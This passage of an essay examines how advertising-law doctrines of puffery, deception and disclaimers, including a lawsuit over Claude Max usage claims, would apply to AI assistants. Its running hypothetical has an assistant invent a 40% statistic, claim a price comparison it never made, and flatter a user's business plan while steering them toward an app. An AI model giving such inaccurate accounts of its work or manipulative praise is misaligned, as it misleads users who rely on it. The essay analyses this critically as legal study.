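Some claims are measurable in principle but too extravagant to believe. One court dismissed a complaint about "the most advanced home gaming system in the universe". In *On Puffery*, Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2019) gives the example of a shop that claims to have the cheapest prices in the universe. She notes that a court might reject liability even if the shop claimed the cheapest prices in West Virginia, which somebody could check. The puffery exception therefore covers some statements that look factual, on the assumption that reasonable buyers won't believe them. Courts often don't require evidence for that assumption.

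The puffery passage in the FTC's 1983 statement takes this approach. The agency "generally will not pursue" obviously exaggerated or puffing claims, but it adds that consumers take some exaggerated claims seriously and that it can act against those. In a footnote, it quotes one of its earlier decisions, which described puffery as a claim that neither the agency nor a consumer would expect to be documented. This description helps mark the boundary, because many people would want to see the data behind "clinically proven" but few would want data for "a taste of heaven".

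The FTC's own example is a television antenna that the seller called an "electronic miracle". The agency accepted that people use "miracle" loosely. But the seller had surrounded the phrase with other grossly exaggerated claims, and the agency concluded that it would make consumers more likely to believe the antenna was better than others. The FTC thought the exaggerations supported one another, though we might expect so many of them to put readers on their guard.

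EU law has a similar exception in Article 5(3) of the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). The article first protects vulnerable people. If a practice is likely to distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, courts judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. The article then preserves the "common and legitimate advertising practice" of making exaggerated statements, or statements "not meant to be taken literally". The exception's placement after this rule suggests that advertisers don't lose the right to obvious hyperbole just because some credulous people might believe it.

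The word "meant" is hard to apply to a language model, since it seems to refer to what the speaker had in mind. The British advertising code, published by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), avoids this problem. It allows obvious exaggerations and claims that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally, "provided they do not materially mislead". A regulator can apply that wording to a chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot means anything.

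### When the speaker knows more

Hand thought whether an opinion was puffery or deception could depend on who gave it and who heard it. If a chemist gives a layman an opinion about a compound, the layman can't evaluate it and reasonably relies on it, but another chemist who had the chance to examine the compound could judge for himself. This is why it mattered so much in *Vulcan Metals* that the buyer had been free to test the vacuum cleaners.

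The FTC likewise usually treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because people can generally rely on it. A surgeon therefore takes a greater risk than a friend in saying "This is the best treatment for your knee."

Whether buyers can easily check a claim themselves also matters. The FTC is more cautious about bringing deception cases over inexpensive products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who disappoints customers loses their repeat business. This reasoning applies better to a slice of pizza than to booking software. The groomer may need months to find out whether clients miss fewer appointments, and by then has moved every client's details into the app.

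### Sentences C and D

Sentence (D) in the assistant's reply, that PawBook cuts missed appointments by 40%, fails every test for puffery. If clients now miss ten appointments a month, the user would expect them to miss six with PawBook, and could check by counting. The figure is specific and believable. The claim closely resembles "50% less mowing", except that the assistant doesn't mention any product testing. As with the breathable product, the user may still take the number to mean that testing was done.

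If the model made up the 40% figure, the claim has no reasonable basis, even if the figure happens to be right. A real study might not be enough either. Suppose PawBook had measured its results at hair salons that had never sent appointment reminders. The effect could be much smaller for a groomer who already texts clients the day before, just as one spring's growth was weak evidence about a mature lawn.

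Courts and authorities in the European Union can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. But the EU directive protects consumers, whom it defines as people acting outside their trade or business. A person choosing software for a planned grooming business may not qualify, and might have to rely on the separate rules against advertising that misleads businesses.

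Sentence (C), "PawBook is the best booking app around", would be puffery on a billboard. It doesn't specify any quality or rival, and it is hard to distinguish from "The Best Beer in America", which another federal appeals court called puffery. The argument for puffery is weaker when the sentence appears in the assistant's reply, for two reasons.

The first is that (D) and (E) follow (C). (D) gives the user a factual reason to think PawBook is the best, as the sauce and dough advertisements did for Papa John's, and (E) claims that the assistant has compared prices with three rivals. The user could reasonably understand (C) as the conclusion of that comparison. The assistant never made one, so the reply misrepresents the basis of the assistant's opinion, which is one of the grounds on which the FTC can act against an opinion.

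A user's relationship with an assistant also differs from a buyer's relationship with a seller. Hand excused sales talk because both sides know the seller doesn't necessarily mean it. A user who asks an assistant for advice about a business plan has no particular reason to think it is selling PawBook. They may also assume that it knows far more about booking software than they do, which makes them more like the layman listening to the chemist than the buyer of the vacuum cleaner business.

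Now suppose that the assistant says instead, "PawBook is the best app for a business like yours." The user has explained that they will work alone, from a van, and need to take deposits from new clients. Those details provide criteria that "best" lacked on the billboard. If PawBook can't take deposits, the recommendation is wrong in a way that the user can demonstrate. Small changes in wording make a considerable difference to what there is to check:

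| What the assistant says | What someone could check |
|---|---|
| "PawBook is the best booking app around." | Nothing definite |
| "PawBook is the best app for a business like yours." | Whether it meets the needs that the user described |
| "PawBook is the best app for you because it takes deposits." | Whether it takes deposits |
| "Of the four apps I looked at, PawBook suits you best." | Whether the assistant looked at four apps |

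A company defending the second sentence could argue that "best" is no more measurable for one groomer than for all of them, and that adding "a business like yours" merely joins two vague phrases. This argument would probably succeed for a billboard, because drivers know the advertiser has never heard of their business. In a conversation, it covers the ranking but not the implied claims that the assistant considered the user's needs and that PawBook meets them.

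That is a prediction, since most of these cases involved advertisements or filings addressed to the public. *Vulcan Metals* is the exception, because Simmons's representatives dealt directly with the buyer. But Hand allowed the praise only because the buyer could investigate for himself, and users often turn to an assistant to avoid investigating.

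## Whether people discount exaggerated claims

Glenn Gold said he chose a law school in Bridgeport, Connecticut, largely because its dean had boasted of "friendly interaction" between students and professors. One professor then bombarded him with questions and lost his temper when Gold was unprepared. The school dismissed Gold after a year for low grades, he sued for fraud, and a jury found in his favor. An appeals court reversed the verdict, reasoning that everyone expects sellers to praise what they sell. *The Best Puffery Article Ever* (Hoffman, 2006) uses cases like this to argue that judges guess how buyers think, and often guess wrong. Marketing researchers have been testing whether buyers discount sellers' praise since the 1970s, and have found that some buyers do, for some claims.

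### Belief in puffed claims

In 1980, Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll studied how much people believed claims in national commercials. By Hoffman's account, respondents believed 39.6% of the puffed claims on average, and 69% of respondents believed that Head & Shoulders shampoo "lathers nice". They believed only 11% of the facts the claims implied. In a second study, people believed that a medicine was "fast and gentle" about as often as they believed it was the brand children's doctors recommend most. A court would probably call "fast and gentle" puffery and ask for evidence that doctors recommend the brand most.

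Someone who believes a puff may still be right, though. The shampoo may well lather nicely, and a buyer who thinks so has lost nothing. The 11% figure is closer to what deception law is about, and it is fairly low. Tushnet estimates that almost any court would grant relief if a claim deceived 25% of consumers, after subtracting those who would have been confused anyway. But 11% is an average, so some of the implied facts may have convinced many more people.

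A later experiment by Perry Haan and Cal Berkey compared grades of puffery from "good" up to "best" and found that the grade made no significant difference to whether people believed the claims. Between 39% and 41% of participants found them believable, and between 27% and 34% found them unbelievable. Only purely fanciful lines, such as "There's a smile in every Hershey Bar", were clearly less believable. The best predictor of belief was experience with the product. Hoffman takes this as evidence that buyers don't learn to ignore puffery, but people tend to keep buying things they like, so some of that belief was probably justified.

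Other experiments have had mixed results on whether trying a product corrects a false impression. Jerry Olson and Philip Dover overbrewed coffee to make it bitter and told some participants that it had "no bitterness". After drinking it, those participants were significantly more likely than the others to think that it wasn't bitter. In another experiment, people who received a ballpoint pen that was worse than advertised lost trust in the advertiser and became less willing to buy the pen. The FTC trusts repeat business to keep sellers of cheap products honest, which seems better supported by the pen experiment than by the coffee experiment.

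People can also recognize an exaggeration and still be influenced by it. The marketing researcher Elizabeth Cowley found that participants judged exaggerated claims less credible than factual ones, but rated the brands more highly after reading the exaggerated claims. She argues that people briefly accept a sentence to understand it, and that this leaves a trace in memory even after they reject the claim.

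Stern and Callister (2020), in *Exploring Variations of Hyperbole and Puffery in Advertising*, found a similar pattern when 597 people each rated one of 20 advertisements. Hyperbolic advertisements scored highest for liking, product quality and buying intention, but also for deceptiveness. Milder puffery had little or no effect compared with plain advertisements. These results fit poorly with the approach of courts, which are most confident about protecting the most exaggerated claims. But they don't prove that the hyperbole misled anyone, since people may simply have enjoyed it.

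### Who is reading, and where

*Puffery in Advertisements* (Xu and Wyer, 2010) uses "puffery" in a slightly different sense, to mean product details that sound important but tell the reader almost nothing. The University of Illinois' *Head-scratching ad claims can alienate consumers, study finds* describes two of the study's examples, a cleansing gel with "Sebopur Complex" and a beer brewed by the "European Pilsen Method". In a popular magazine, such details impressed readers who thought they knew less than the intended audience, because they assumed the details meant something to people who knew more. Readers who considered themselves well informed saw the same details as a trick and reacted badly. In a professional magazine, the details generally improved both groups' opinions of the product.

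Someone who asks an assistant about booking software is usually the less informed reader. If Xu and Wyer's result carries over to chatbots, the users who most need to discount empty technical praise are the least likely to do so.

Studies of real purchases find smaller effects, or effects that are hard to interpret. Airbnb hosts often rewrite their descriptions while the property stays the same, so Michael Thomas could track bookings as the wording of more than 219,000 listings changed. University of Missouri's *Why ‘charming’ matters* (2026) reports that adding words such as "charming" or "cozy" raised bookings by roughly 0.2%, about as much as adding a fact about an amenity or the location. No single host would notice an increase that small. The law treats only the fact as something guests rely on, even though the adjectives had about the same effect. Thomas found no sign in the reviews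 that guests regretted their bookings.

Larger purchases may make people more careful. Washington State University's *Exaggerated claims help online businesses sell faster but for less* (2025) describes a study of online businesses for sale, in which listings with puffery sold about 12% faster but at a negotiated price 66% lower on average. Owners of weak businesses may exaggerate more, so the puffery didn't necessarily lower the price. On eBay, more sellers made unverified claims about giving to charity just after Hurricane Katrina. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that buyers didn't favor those listings when they could choose ones verified through eBay's Giving Works program, and the sellers soon dropped the claims. Those were factual claims rather than puffery, but they suggest that people discount unverified claims more readily when verified ones are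 available.

If puffery is protected because people ignore it, the protection is poorly justified for advertisements and even less justified for an AI assistant. Readers of an advertisement know that a seller wrote it, and a sizable minority still believes the praise. An AI company that relies on this justification should have to show that its users discount what the assistant tells them.

### Praise that gives something up

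Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2014), in *Persuasive Puffery*, defend puffery without assuming that buyers either ignore it or fully believe it. In their model, a seller who praises one feature gives up the chance to praise another, so buyers infer that the praised feature is the product's relative strength, even though they don't believe it is superb.

Suppose PawBook is good at either reminders or deposits, with equal probability. Its strong feature has a quality of 3 and its weak feature a quality of 1, and only the seller knows which is which. Half of all buyers care mainly about reminders and half mainly about deposits, but the seller can't tell them apart. Each buyer works out

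$$v = w_1q_1 + w_2q_2 - p,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the expected qualities of the two features, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the buyer's weights (3 for the preferred feature and 1 for the other), and $p$ is the price, here 10. Buyers also have personal reasons that the seller can't see, so $v$ determines only the chance of a purchase:

$$P = \frac{e^v}{1+e^v}.$$

If the seller praises neither feature, buyers expect each to have a quality of 2. Every buyer's $v$ is then $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 2 - 10 = -2$, which gives a 12% chance of a sale. The table shows what happens when the seller praises one feature and buyers infer that it is the stronger one.

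| What the seller praises | Buyer who wants reminders | Buyer who wants deposits | Average chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $v=-2$, 12% | $v=-2$, 12% | 12% |
| Reminders | $v=0$, 50% | $v=-4$, 2% | 26% |
| Deposits | $v=-4$, 2% | $v=0$, 50% | 26% |

The seller does equally well by praising either feature, so it has no reason to praise the wrong one, and buyers can take the praise as information. Praise also more than doubles sales, because few people would have bought without it. It wins over many of the buyers who want the praised feature and loses only a few of the others.

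For a popular product, the effect reverses. At a price of 6, everyone starts with a $v$ of 2 and an 88% chance of buying. Praise raises that chance to 98% for half of them and lowers it to 50% for the rest, so the average falls to 74% and the seller does better without praising the product.

The argument also covers praise for a whole product, if the seller has another one to sell. A restaurant that claims to have the world's best hot dogs may not convince anybody, but diners still learn that its hot dogs are better than its hamburgers. But an assistant that calls every business plan brilliant gives up nothing by praising one more, so the dog groomer learns nothing from "This is a brilliant plan."

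The seller's praise is credible only if the seller doesn't know what each buyer wants. If it knows, it will praise reminders to one buyer and deposits to the other, whatever the app is good at. Chakraborty and Harbaugh call this pandering. Buyers who recognize it ignore the praise, so knowing more about its customers hurts the seller by lowering the chance of a sale back to 12%.

An assistant told that the groomer needs to take deposits has exactly this knowledge. A rational user who knows the assistant is trying to sell PawBook would ignore its praise for the deposit feature, because that praise carries no information. If the user instead thinks the assistant is neutral, they would take the praise at face value and have a 50% chance of buying, even when deposits are PawBook's weak point and its true value to them is −4. The best economic defense of puffery in a brochure therefore doesn't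 extend to personalized praise from an assistant with something to sell.

### Noise that stops people looking

Bao, Dukes and Xiao (2026), in *Puffery as Occlusion*, assume the opposite, that puffery is pure noise and persuades nobody. They show that it can still change what people buy by discouraging a buyer from learning things that would have turned her away from the seller's product. This happens if and only if the buyer has limited attention and already leans toward that product.

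A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both conditions are needed. The groomer thinks there is a 75% chance that PawBook is 4 points better for them than a rival app, and a 25% chance that it is 4 points worse. Without further research, they would buy PawBook. Research would save them 4 points a quarter of the time, so it is worth 1 point on average.

If PawBook's page is short and clear, reading it properly might take the groomer half a point of effort. The groomer reads it, and a quarter of the time they discover that the rival is better and PawBook loses the sale. If PawBook instead fills the page with words like "seamless" and "game-changing", finding the facts takes 1.5 points of effort. The groomer then stops reading and buys PawBook every time, even though they don't believe the praise.

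If the groomer had favored the rival by the same odds, padding the page would have been a mistake, because a groomer who gave up reading would always buy the rival, while one who read on would choose PawBook a quarter of the time. If reading took no effort, the groomer would read everything and the padding would make no difference.

This undermines the legal doctrine in a different way from the experiments on belief. Courts reason that a claim nobody believes leaves nobody worse off, but in this model it can. The harm might not show up in reviews like those on Airbnb, because a guest who never looked at the better apartment wouldn't know they had missed it.

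Assistants can pad their answers too. A user who asks about their own business plan usually leans toward it already, and may not read through four paragraphs of encouragement to reach a sentence about local competition. The fact that users skim wouldn't excuse the padding, because skimming is how they miss that sentence. But users can ask an assistant for just the drawbacks, which they can't do with a brochure, and that makes the drawbacks easier to find.

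### Hoffman's case against immunity

Hoffman thinks it is paradoxical that courts protect puffery on the assumption that it doesn't influence consumers, when sellers pay for it because it works. Worse, the law mostly treats consumers as a single group when judging whether a claim is deceptive. A seller can therefore aim its praise at the people most likely to believe it and keep its immunity because most consumers don't believe it.

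Some economists object that regulating exaggerated claims would backfire. They argue that disappointed buyers learn to distrust exaggeration and competitors expose it, but that buyers who expect the government to protect them become less careful. Hoffman replies that people seem to believe puffery more as they gain experience with a product, and that well-publicized enforcement might make them more alert, at least for a while. He accepts that puffery can help people identify good brands and that some buyers enjoy the optimism, but he compares it to a factory that makes useful goods while polluting the neighborhood.

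His remedy is "presumed liability". If a court identified a statement as puffery, it would presume that the statement implied false facts and that buyers relied on them. The seller could rebut this by showing any one of three things:

- It didn't intend to mislead.
- Most of the audience didn't rely on the statement.
- The statement implied no false facts.

This gives sellers a reason to test their slogans before using them, which they can usually do more cheaply than buyers or courts can. Hoffman admits that testing would be expensive for small businesses and might lead some to stop puffing altogether.

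The proposal has a serious gap when applied to AI, because a company could often show that it didn't intend to mislead anyone with a particular sentence, since nobody there knew the model would write it. The proposal would have to drop the defense about intent or apply it to how the company trained and instructed the model. The other two defenses would work better. The company often has records of what users asked next and whether they took the advice, which is better evidence of reliance than most advertisers have. "Most of the audience" would have to mean most users who get similar answers, since each answer goes to only one user.

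### Tushnet's case for a narrower doctrine

Tushnet agrees that puffery works, and points out that the FTC has in effect admitted it. In 1977, the agency ordered C&H Sugar not to claim without evidence that its sugar was superior to other granulated sugar. In 1995, it relaxed the order to let the company say "C&H tastes best", because competitors were making such claims and C&H couldn't answer them. C&H wouldn't have needed puffery to compete if shoppers ignored it. The FTC also requires paid endorsers to disclose the payment, even if they say only that a company's clothes are cool. This rule would be pointless if nobody relied on such opinions.

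Tushnet still wants to keep part of the puffery doctrine, for a different reason. Some claims are too hard for a court to evaluate, and judges are well placed to recognize them. "Better pizza" would remain protected even if a survey showed that the slogan sold a lot of pizza, because a trial couldn't establish whether the pizza was better. On this view, the doctrine rests on the limits of what courts can decide, so it doesn't need a theory of what consumers believe.

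That would take away several defenses that sellers now use. Exaggeration alone would no longer excuse a claim. If an insurer promises to save drivers a million dollars, a court should ask whether many of them expect a significant saving as a result, and whether that expectation is false. Sellers also could not defend a word just by showing that it has several meanings. When the FTC studied terms such as "green" and "eco-friendly", 61% of consumers took them to mean that a product was made from recycled materials, and 27% that it had no negative environmental impact. Each of those meanings is specific enough to test, so the FTC advises marketers not to use such terms without qualification.

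A claim can be factual even if the buyer doesn't understand it. One court treated "1080p" on a television as puffery partly because the buyer didn't know what it meant. Tushnet thinks this was a mistake, because an engineer could easily check whether a television displays a 1080p signal, and buyers can want a feature without being able to explain it. Likewise, if an assistant tells the groomer that PawBook uses "end-to-end encryption", that is a factual claim even if the groomer doesn't know what the term means.

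Tushnet's version gives AI companies a defense that doesn't depend on users being skeptical. Courts could refuse to consider whether "This is a brilliant plan" was deceptive, even if every user believed it, because judges can't assess how good a business plan is. This would hurt people who sign leases after such praise. But courts could still decide whether PawBook's maker had paid for the recommendation, or whether the assistant had compared any prices.

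The boundary may also move, because testers can question a model in ways that they can't question a salesman. They can give it a thousand business plans, including some with obviously fatal flaws, and count how many it calls brilliant. This would show whether the assistant's praise depends at all on the quality of the plan, which a court could judge without knowing anything about dog grooming. It wouldn't settle whether the groomer's plan is any good.

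## The reasonable consumer, and how to prove what people understood

When a claim is specific enough to be false, the seller can't defend it as puffery, and the dispute is then about what people took it to mean. For example, "twenty times more usage" can be true over an afternoon but false over a month. Before a court can call such a claim deceptive, it has to decide whose interpretation counts, and someone has to find out what that interpretation was.

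### Whose reading counts

California courts apply a test similar to the FTC's "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. They ask whether advertising could mislead a significant portion of the public, or of the consumers the seller targeted, even when those people act reasonably. Neither test sets a percentage, but a seller will find it hard to dismiss a misconception as unreasonable if a fifth of buyers share it.

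The FTC adjusts its standard when an advertisement targets a particular group. Children have a limited ability to spot exaggeration, so the FTC considers that a reading that would be unreasonable for an adult may be reasonable for a child. In a case about trips abroad for a non-existent operation, the agency's complaint focused on seriously ill people, whose hopes made them more likely to give up conventional treatment. The adjustment can also help the seller, as when the FTC judges a drug advertisement addressed to doctors by what doctors know.

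The FTC gives children, the elderly and the terminally ill as examples of targeted groups, and whether another group qualifies depends on the facts. An advertiser chooses such a group in advance, by buying space in a comic or a medical journal. A chatbot's operator may not choose its audience, but a conversation can reveal that the user is twelve or has just had a frightening diagnosis, and the model can adapt its answer accordingly. The FTC could reasonably treat everyone who gets that kind of answer as a targeted group, because its test covers practices that affect a particular group as well as those directed at one.

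European law judges a practice by its effect on one typical consumer rather than on a share of the public. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) describes this "average consumer" as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A practice that sways only more credulous people is lawful, unless the directive's rule on vulnerable groups applies.

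The two approaches can lead to different results. Suppose one buyer in five misreads an offer. An American court could call that a significant minority, while a European court might conclude that the average consumer understood the offer.

### Compass Banca and cognitive bias

The law's "average consumer" sounds more careful than most people are. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this problem in November 2024, in a case about an Italian lender, Compass Banca. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, describe how the bank gave customers a loan contract and an insurance contract to sign at the same time. The insurance covered some risks unrelated to the loan. Customers could refuse it, but Italy's competition authority found that many thought the two contracts were a single, inseparable offer.

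The authority wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank thought this disproportionate and proposed other commitments. The authority considered them insufficient and fined the bank €4.7 million in November 2019. The bank appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer should still be defined as *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory, when research shows that real people often aren't rational.

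Without using that term, the Court held that someone can be reasonably observant and still have cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment, so national courts may take these into account. In an earlier case, it had accepted that a trader who supplies all the required information can still mislead people by overemphasizing part of it. But a risk of bias isn't enough to make a practice unfair. The evidence has to establish that, in the particular circumstances, the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behavior.

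Hinrichs and De Hert think this threshold is rather high, and expect courts in different countries to disagree about when a case meets it. They also note that the Court did not take up the idea that everyone is vulnerable in some situations. Some scholars consider this idea especially important online, where a designer can detect a person's weaknesses or create new ones. The Court called the bank's practice "framing", but *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out that the word usually refers to a bias in people's thinking, not to something a business does.

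After *Compass Banca*, a company can't argue that the average consumer is immune to bias. But a regulator who suspects that an assistant's flattery makes users more willing to buy would need evidence about that assistant and its users, not just psychology textbooks.

### Kahn v. Anthropic

Anthropic sells access to its AI model Claude by monthly subscription. In the first half of 2026, it charged $17 to $20 for its Pro plan, $100 for Max 5x and $200 for Max 20x. On its website, it promised Max subscribers "5x or 20x more usage than Pro". Karl Kahn, who had upgraded to Max 20x in April, sued in June on behalf of all Max subscribers, and Solomon Smith became a second plaintiff.

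The multiples were accurate for a five-hour session. But subscribers also had a weekly limit, and Max's weekly limits were not 5 or 20 times Pro's. Kahn alleged that one fully used session could consume 15% of his weekly allowance. At that rate, the allowance would run out during the seventh such session.

In his *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026), Kahn calculated the weekly multiples from emails that Anthropic sent in July 2025. The emails gave the weekly hours of Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, that most users could expect. Each subscriber received figures only for their own plan, so nobody could compare the plans from a single email. The table's last column shows each plan's price divided by its weekly multiple, taking $20 as the price of Pro.

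| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly hours of Sonnet 4 | Multiple of Pro | Price per multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 40–80 | 1 | $20 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 3.5 | $29 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 6 | $33 |

Anthropic also advertised Max 20x as a 50% saving. This is correct if the advertised multiples are, because Max 20x costs $200, or $10 for each multiple of Pro's usage, while Max 5x costs $100, or $20 for each. On the weekly figures, Max 20x costs about 17% more per unit of usage than Max 5x. However, the weekly figures cover one model and date from about nine months before Kahn bought the top plan, so they don't establish how much usage he received.

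Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Mealey's *Anthropic* (2026), it argued that the terms clearly referred to additional use per session and that only "impermissible leaps" could lead to another conclusion. The company relied partly on an asterisk after "more usage" on one of the main sales pages. The asterisk led to a notice that usage limits applied. The notice linked to a help page, which linked to another page that discussed the Max plans.

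Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found the Claude Max advertising plausibly misleading in his *Order on Motion to Dismiss* of November 6, 2026. Because customers pay by the month, he thought they could plausibly expect 5 or 20 times more usage per month. He answered the asterisk defense by saying that the explanation about sessions was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*).

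The wording was a problem as well as the distance, because "usage limits apply" was consistent with both readings of the promise. A customer who read it could still believe that the limits themselves were 20 times higher. Even if Anthropic's reading is also reasonable, that would not be a defense under the FTC's test.

The judge sorted the claims as follows:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Smith's claim under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Continues |
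| Kahn's claim under the same act | Dismissed, but he may add detail |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Continues |
| Breach of contract | Continues |
| Claims under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws | Dismissed |
| Claim that Anthropic unfairly tightened limits during billing periods | Dismissed |

Kahn's claim under the act failed because he hadn't given enough detail to show he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. The dog groomer, who wants booking software for a business, would have the same difficulty. Tse found the advertising plausibly misleading, so the other dismissals don't mean he thought the sales pages were clear.

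He also did not decide that Anthropic had deceived anyone. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and considers whether the plaintiffs could win by proving those allegations. California's federal courts rarely dismiss a deception claim at this stage, because how consumers would understand an advertisement is usually a question of fact. They dismiss one only if the advertisement itself makes it impossible to prove that a reasonable consumer is likely to be deceived.

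Tse gave the plaintiffs until December 2 to amend their complaint, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026). In November, Anthropic replaced Max 20x with Ultra, a plan at the same price that it advertises as having ten times Pro's weekly capacity. The new wording shows that an ad needs little space to state the period the multiple covers, though it isn't an admission that the old wording misled people.

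### When a disclaimer corrects an impression

A disclaimer works if people who view the whole advertisement as they normally would come away with a true belief. The FTC therefore considers the overall impression rather than whether the correct information was somewhere on the page. Many people glance only at the headline. In one case, the company's own expert testified that consumers typically spend a few seconds at most on advertisements like the ones in dispute.

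Whether a fine-print disclosure is adequate depends on the importance of what it discloses as well as the size of the print. Litton Industries advertised the results of a survey of independent service technicians, and disclosed in fine print that it had surveyed only Litton-authorized agencies. The FTC held that the fine print couldn't correct the headline, because it changed who the survey's respondents were. But the FTC accepted fine print for the words "Litton and one other brand" in the same campaign, because that qualification was of limited relevance.

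Small text can also be enough to correct a misleading claim if people have to read it. The FTC once excused a possibly misleading headline about a contest because nobody could enter without reading the text below, which removed the false impression. According to Kahn's complaint, however, customers could subscribe without opening the help pages.

A seller's spoken claims can also lead customers to ignore a written disclaimer. Peacock Buick, a car dealer, argued that it had informed customers in its sales contracts that they didn't need credit life insurance to get a loan. The FTC rejected this defense because some customers had ignored the written warning after the dealer's staff deceived them orally. An AI assistant that talks with a user for an hour could similarly draw attention away from a notice at the bottom of the screen.

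Correcting a claim later often isn't enough. If a deceptive statement first brings the buyer to the seller, the seller may have broken the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A money-back guarantee doesn't solve the problem either, because returning a large appliance and finding another takes time and money. And a routine qualification may not undo a strong promise. The makers of Listerine said it would not absolutely prevent colds but promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that the false message remained.

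European courts have reached similar conclusions about packaging. Hinrichs and De Hert cite *Teekanne*, in which the Court of Justice accepted that pictures on a package might mislead buyers even when the list of ingredients is correct.

Suppose the assistant claims that PawBook cuts missed appointments by 40%, then adds "results may vary". The groomer would probably still think that 40% was typical. If the figure came from a real study of hair salons that had never sent reminders, saying so would be much more informative, because it would give the groomer a reason to expect a smaller effect. If the assistant invented the figure, neither addition would help. A general notice that a chatbot's answers may contain errors has the same weakness as "results may vary", since it doesn't identify the error.

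### Surveys and control groups

Judges often decide what an advertisement means by reading it themselves. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, describes a case about a television commercial that offered prizes for "Pepsi points", including a fighter jet. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have thought the jet was a real offer. She may well have been right, but Pepsi had aimed the commercial at teenagers, and Arbel asks how the law equipped a judge to know, on her own, what teenagers thought.

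The FTC also starts by reading the advertisement. When the wording and context don't settle what it implies, the agency needs outside evidence, such as consumer testimony, expert opinion or a survey. It once dismissed its own complaint against companies that sold unmarked crafts in Alaska, because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand.

A survey needs a control group because some people will give the wrong answer whatever the advertisement contains. They guess, skim, or remember something from elsewhere. Suppose an expert in *Kahn* recruited 600 people who were thinking of subscribing to an AI service and assigned them at random to two groups. The test group would see the original sales page. The control group would see the same page with the promise changed to "20x more usage per five-hour session, 6x per week". The expert would ask everyone how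 much usage they would get over a month compared with Pro, with "don't know" as an option.

With invented results, the calculation looks like this:

| Group | People | Answered "20 times as much" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: original page | 300 | 162 | 54% |
| Control: corrected page | 300 | 63 | 21% |
| Net share misled | | | 33 points |

The expert subtracts the 21% in the control group because they misunderstood a page that stated the facts. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, which puts the true figure between 26% and 40%. Even the low end is above 25%, the level at which Tushnet estimates almost any court would grant relief.

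The choice of control can matter more than the number of respondents. A good control removes the misleading element and keeps everything else. If the expert kept the original promise in the control version and only enlarged the asterisk, 45% of that group might still give the wrong answer. The net share would fall to 9 points, although the original page misled just as many people. Removing the multiples would raise the net share, because hardly anyone in the control group would think of the number 20, but it would also count the effect of the accurate statement about sessions against the advertisement.

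An average can also conceal a group that the law would protect. Suppose a tenth of buyers have never had a subscription with usage limits, and the page misleads 60% of them but only 5% of everyone else, after subtracting the control group's errors. The overall figure is

$$0.1 \times 60\% + 0.9 \times 5\% = 10.5\%,$$

which a seller might call insignificant. If the seller had aimed the page at newcomers, the relevant figure would be 60%.

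The net share doesn't establish that the misunderstanding was material. To test that, the expert could ask both groups how much they would pay for the plan, or whether they would choose a cheaper one.

### When every user gets a different answer

Kahn and Smith have an advantage because Anthropic's subscribers saw much the same promise, so one survey could provide evidence about all of them. A model's answers can vary more. One groomer may read that PawBook cuts missed appointments by 40%, another that it "can help with no-shows", and a third may get an answer that doesn't mention missed appointments. Testing how people understand the first answer doesn't show how often the model gives it.

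An investigator therefore has to sample answers as well as people. Suppose one in five of the assistant's answers about PawBook contains the invented figure, half the people who read such an answer believe it, and the other answers mislead nobody. The assistant then misleads 10% of all users who ask about PawBook. The investigator doesn't know this and has the budget for 1,000 readers. If $m$ is the number of answers tested and $n$ the number of readers for each, the standard error of the estimate is

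$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the share of misled readers varies between answers, and $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much readers of the same answer differ. In this example they are 0.04 and 0.05. Testing five answers on 200 readers each gives a standard error of about 9 points, nearly as large as the 10% the investigator is trying to measure. There is also a 33% chance that none of the five answers contains the figure. Testing 200 answers on five readers each reduces the standard error to 1.6 points with the same 1,000 readers. For simplicity, this calculation leaves out the control group, whose members would read corrected versions of the same answers.

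The company could argue that 10% is too few to count as a significant minority. The better figure is probably 50%, the share of people who believed the claim after the assistant made it to them. The FTC's older decisions refer to the people "to whom the representation is addressed", and the assistant never addressed the invented figure to the other users. A business that printed a false number in every fifth brochure couldn't defend itself by pointing to the four accurate ones. The frequency of the error still affects how many people were harmed and whether a regulator should spend its time on the case.

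The sample should come from real conversations where possible, because testers' questions may provoke errors that ordinary users rarely see, or miss the ones users do see. It also has to match the version of the model that was running at the time. Even then, survey respondents are reading somebody else's conversation, and they can read "This is a brilliant plan" more coolly than the person whose plan it is.

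The company could avoid this last problem by testing its own users. It could give a randomly chosen half of them a corrected answer, ask both halves what they understood, and then correct the error for everyone. An outside plaintiff can't run that experiment and would have to rely on the company's records and on respondents who read transcripts.

### Simulated consumers

Surveys are expensive and slow. Arbel cites a 2004 estimate that each survey costs the US government $65,000. A federal agency that wants to question ten or more people also needs approval from the White House budget office, after a 60-day public comment period. Arbel proposes asking language models instead, because they were trained on an enormous amount of writing by ordinary people.

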